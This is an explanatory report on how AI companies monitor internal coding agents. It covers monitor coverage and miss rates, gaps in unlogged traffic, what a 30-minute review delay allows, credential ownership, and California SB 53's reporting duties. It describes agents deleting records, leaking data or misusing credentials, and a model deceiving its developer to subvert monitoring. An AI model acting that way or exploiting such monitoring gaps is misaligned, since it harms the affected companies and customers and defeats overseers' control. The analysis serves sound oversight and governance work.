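Monitoring can detect misconduct that never appears in a pull request. In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Carlucci and colleagues report from this account that a language model reviews about 99.9% of the agents' traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Over five months, this monitoring produced about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity.

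The 1,000 escalations over five months come to six or seven a day, which a small team could investigate. But the number of escalations does not show how many problems the monitor misses. Suppose half of the escalations were real problems. If the monitor detects 90% of real problems, it missed about 56, but if it detects only 30%, it missed nearly 1,200. The coverage figure does not show which rate is closer to the truth, because it measures only how much the monitor reads.

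The unmonitored 0.1% could matter too. If it consists of random sessions, an agent that misbehaves repeatedly will almost certainly appear in the monitored traffic. If it all comes from one team whose tool does not send logs, nobody will notice what that team's agents do.

People have to handle whatever the monitor finds, and they can review much less than the monitor can. Carlucci and colleagues report that human reviewers at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. Anthropic also said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations detect the behaviour of misaligned models. Companies can measure this by planting known examples of misconduct in the logs and counting how many reach a person.

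What a 30-minute delay allows depends on the harm. The table assumes that the monitor recognises the problem and that somebody responds promptly.

| What the agent does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Deletes records that have no backup | Learn what happened and remove the permission; the records are gone |
| Sends customers' data to an outside address | Revoke the credential to stop further leaks; the first one has happened |
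| Creates an expensive database | Delete it after an hour or so of charges |
| Proposes code that lacks an access check, for release the next day | Withdraw the code before any customer is affected |
| Uses a credential for something outside its task, without doing damage | Narrow the credential before another agent misuses it |

In the first two cases, monitoring can only reveal a loss and help prevent the next one. It can limit harm in the third case and prevent it in the last two. The monitor finds the missing access check in time only because the release doesn't happen until the next day.

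### Who grants access, and what California requires

Someone has to own an agent's credential before anyone can narrow its permissions. There is little public evidence on who grants agents access and who removes it. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for the policy on this access in the frontier companies' documents. The approval rule Amazon adopted after the Kiro outage covers granting production access but includes little about removing it.

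Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code. They also cite a finding that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. If developers also feel less ownership of the credentials agents use, the person formally responsible for an agent's access may be the least likely to remember it exists. A company can check this in its own records by listing every credential its agents used in the past month, who approved each one and when it expires.

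California's SB 53 imposes legal duties on the largest AI developers that cover their internal use of AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally.

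The company must send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments. It must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use.

The law's thresholds are far above the losses in most incidents with coding agents. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A critical safety incident usually requires injury, death or harm from such a risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mistakenly deleting a developer's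 production database would not normally meet either definition.

SB 53 also leaves companies to decide where to enforce their rules. It requires them to describe governance practices that ensure they carry out the framework, but it does not specify who should approve an agent's credential or how quickly someone must revoke it. The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information, so it is unlikely to show which company's controls failed or in which layer.
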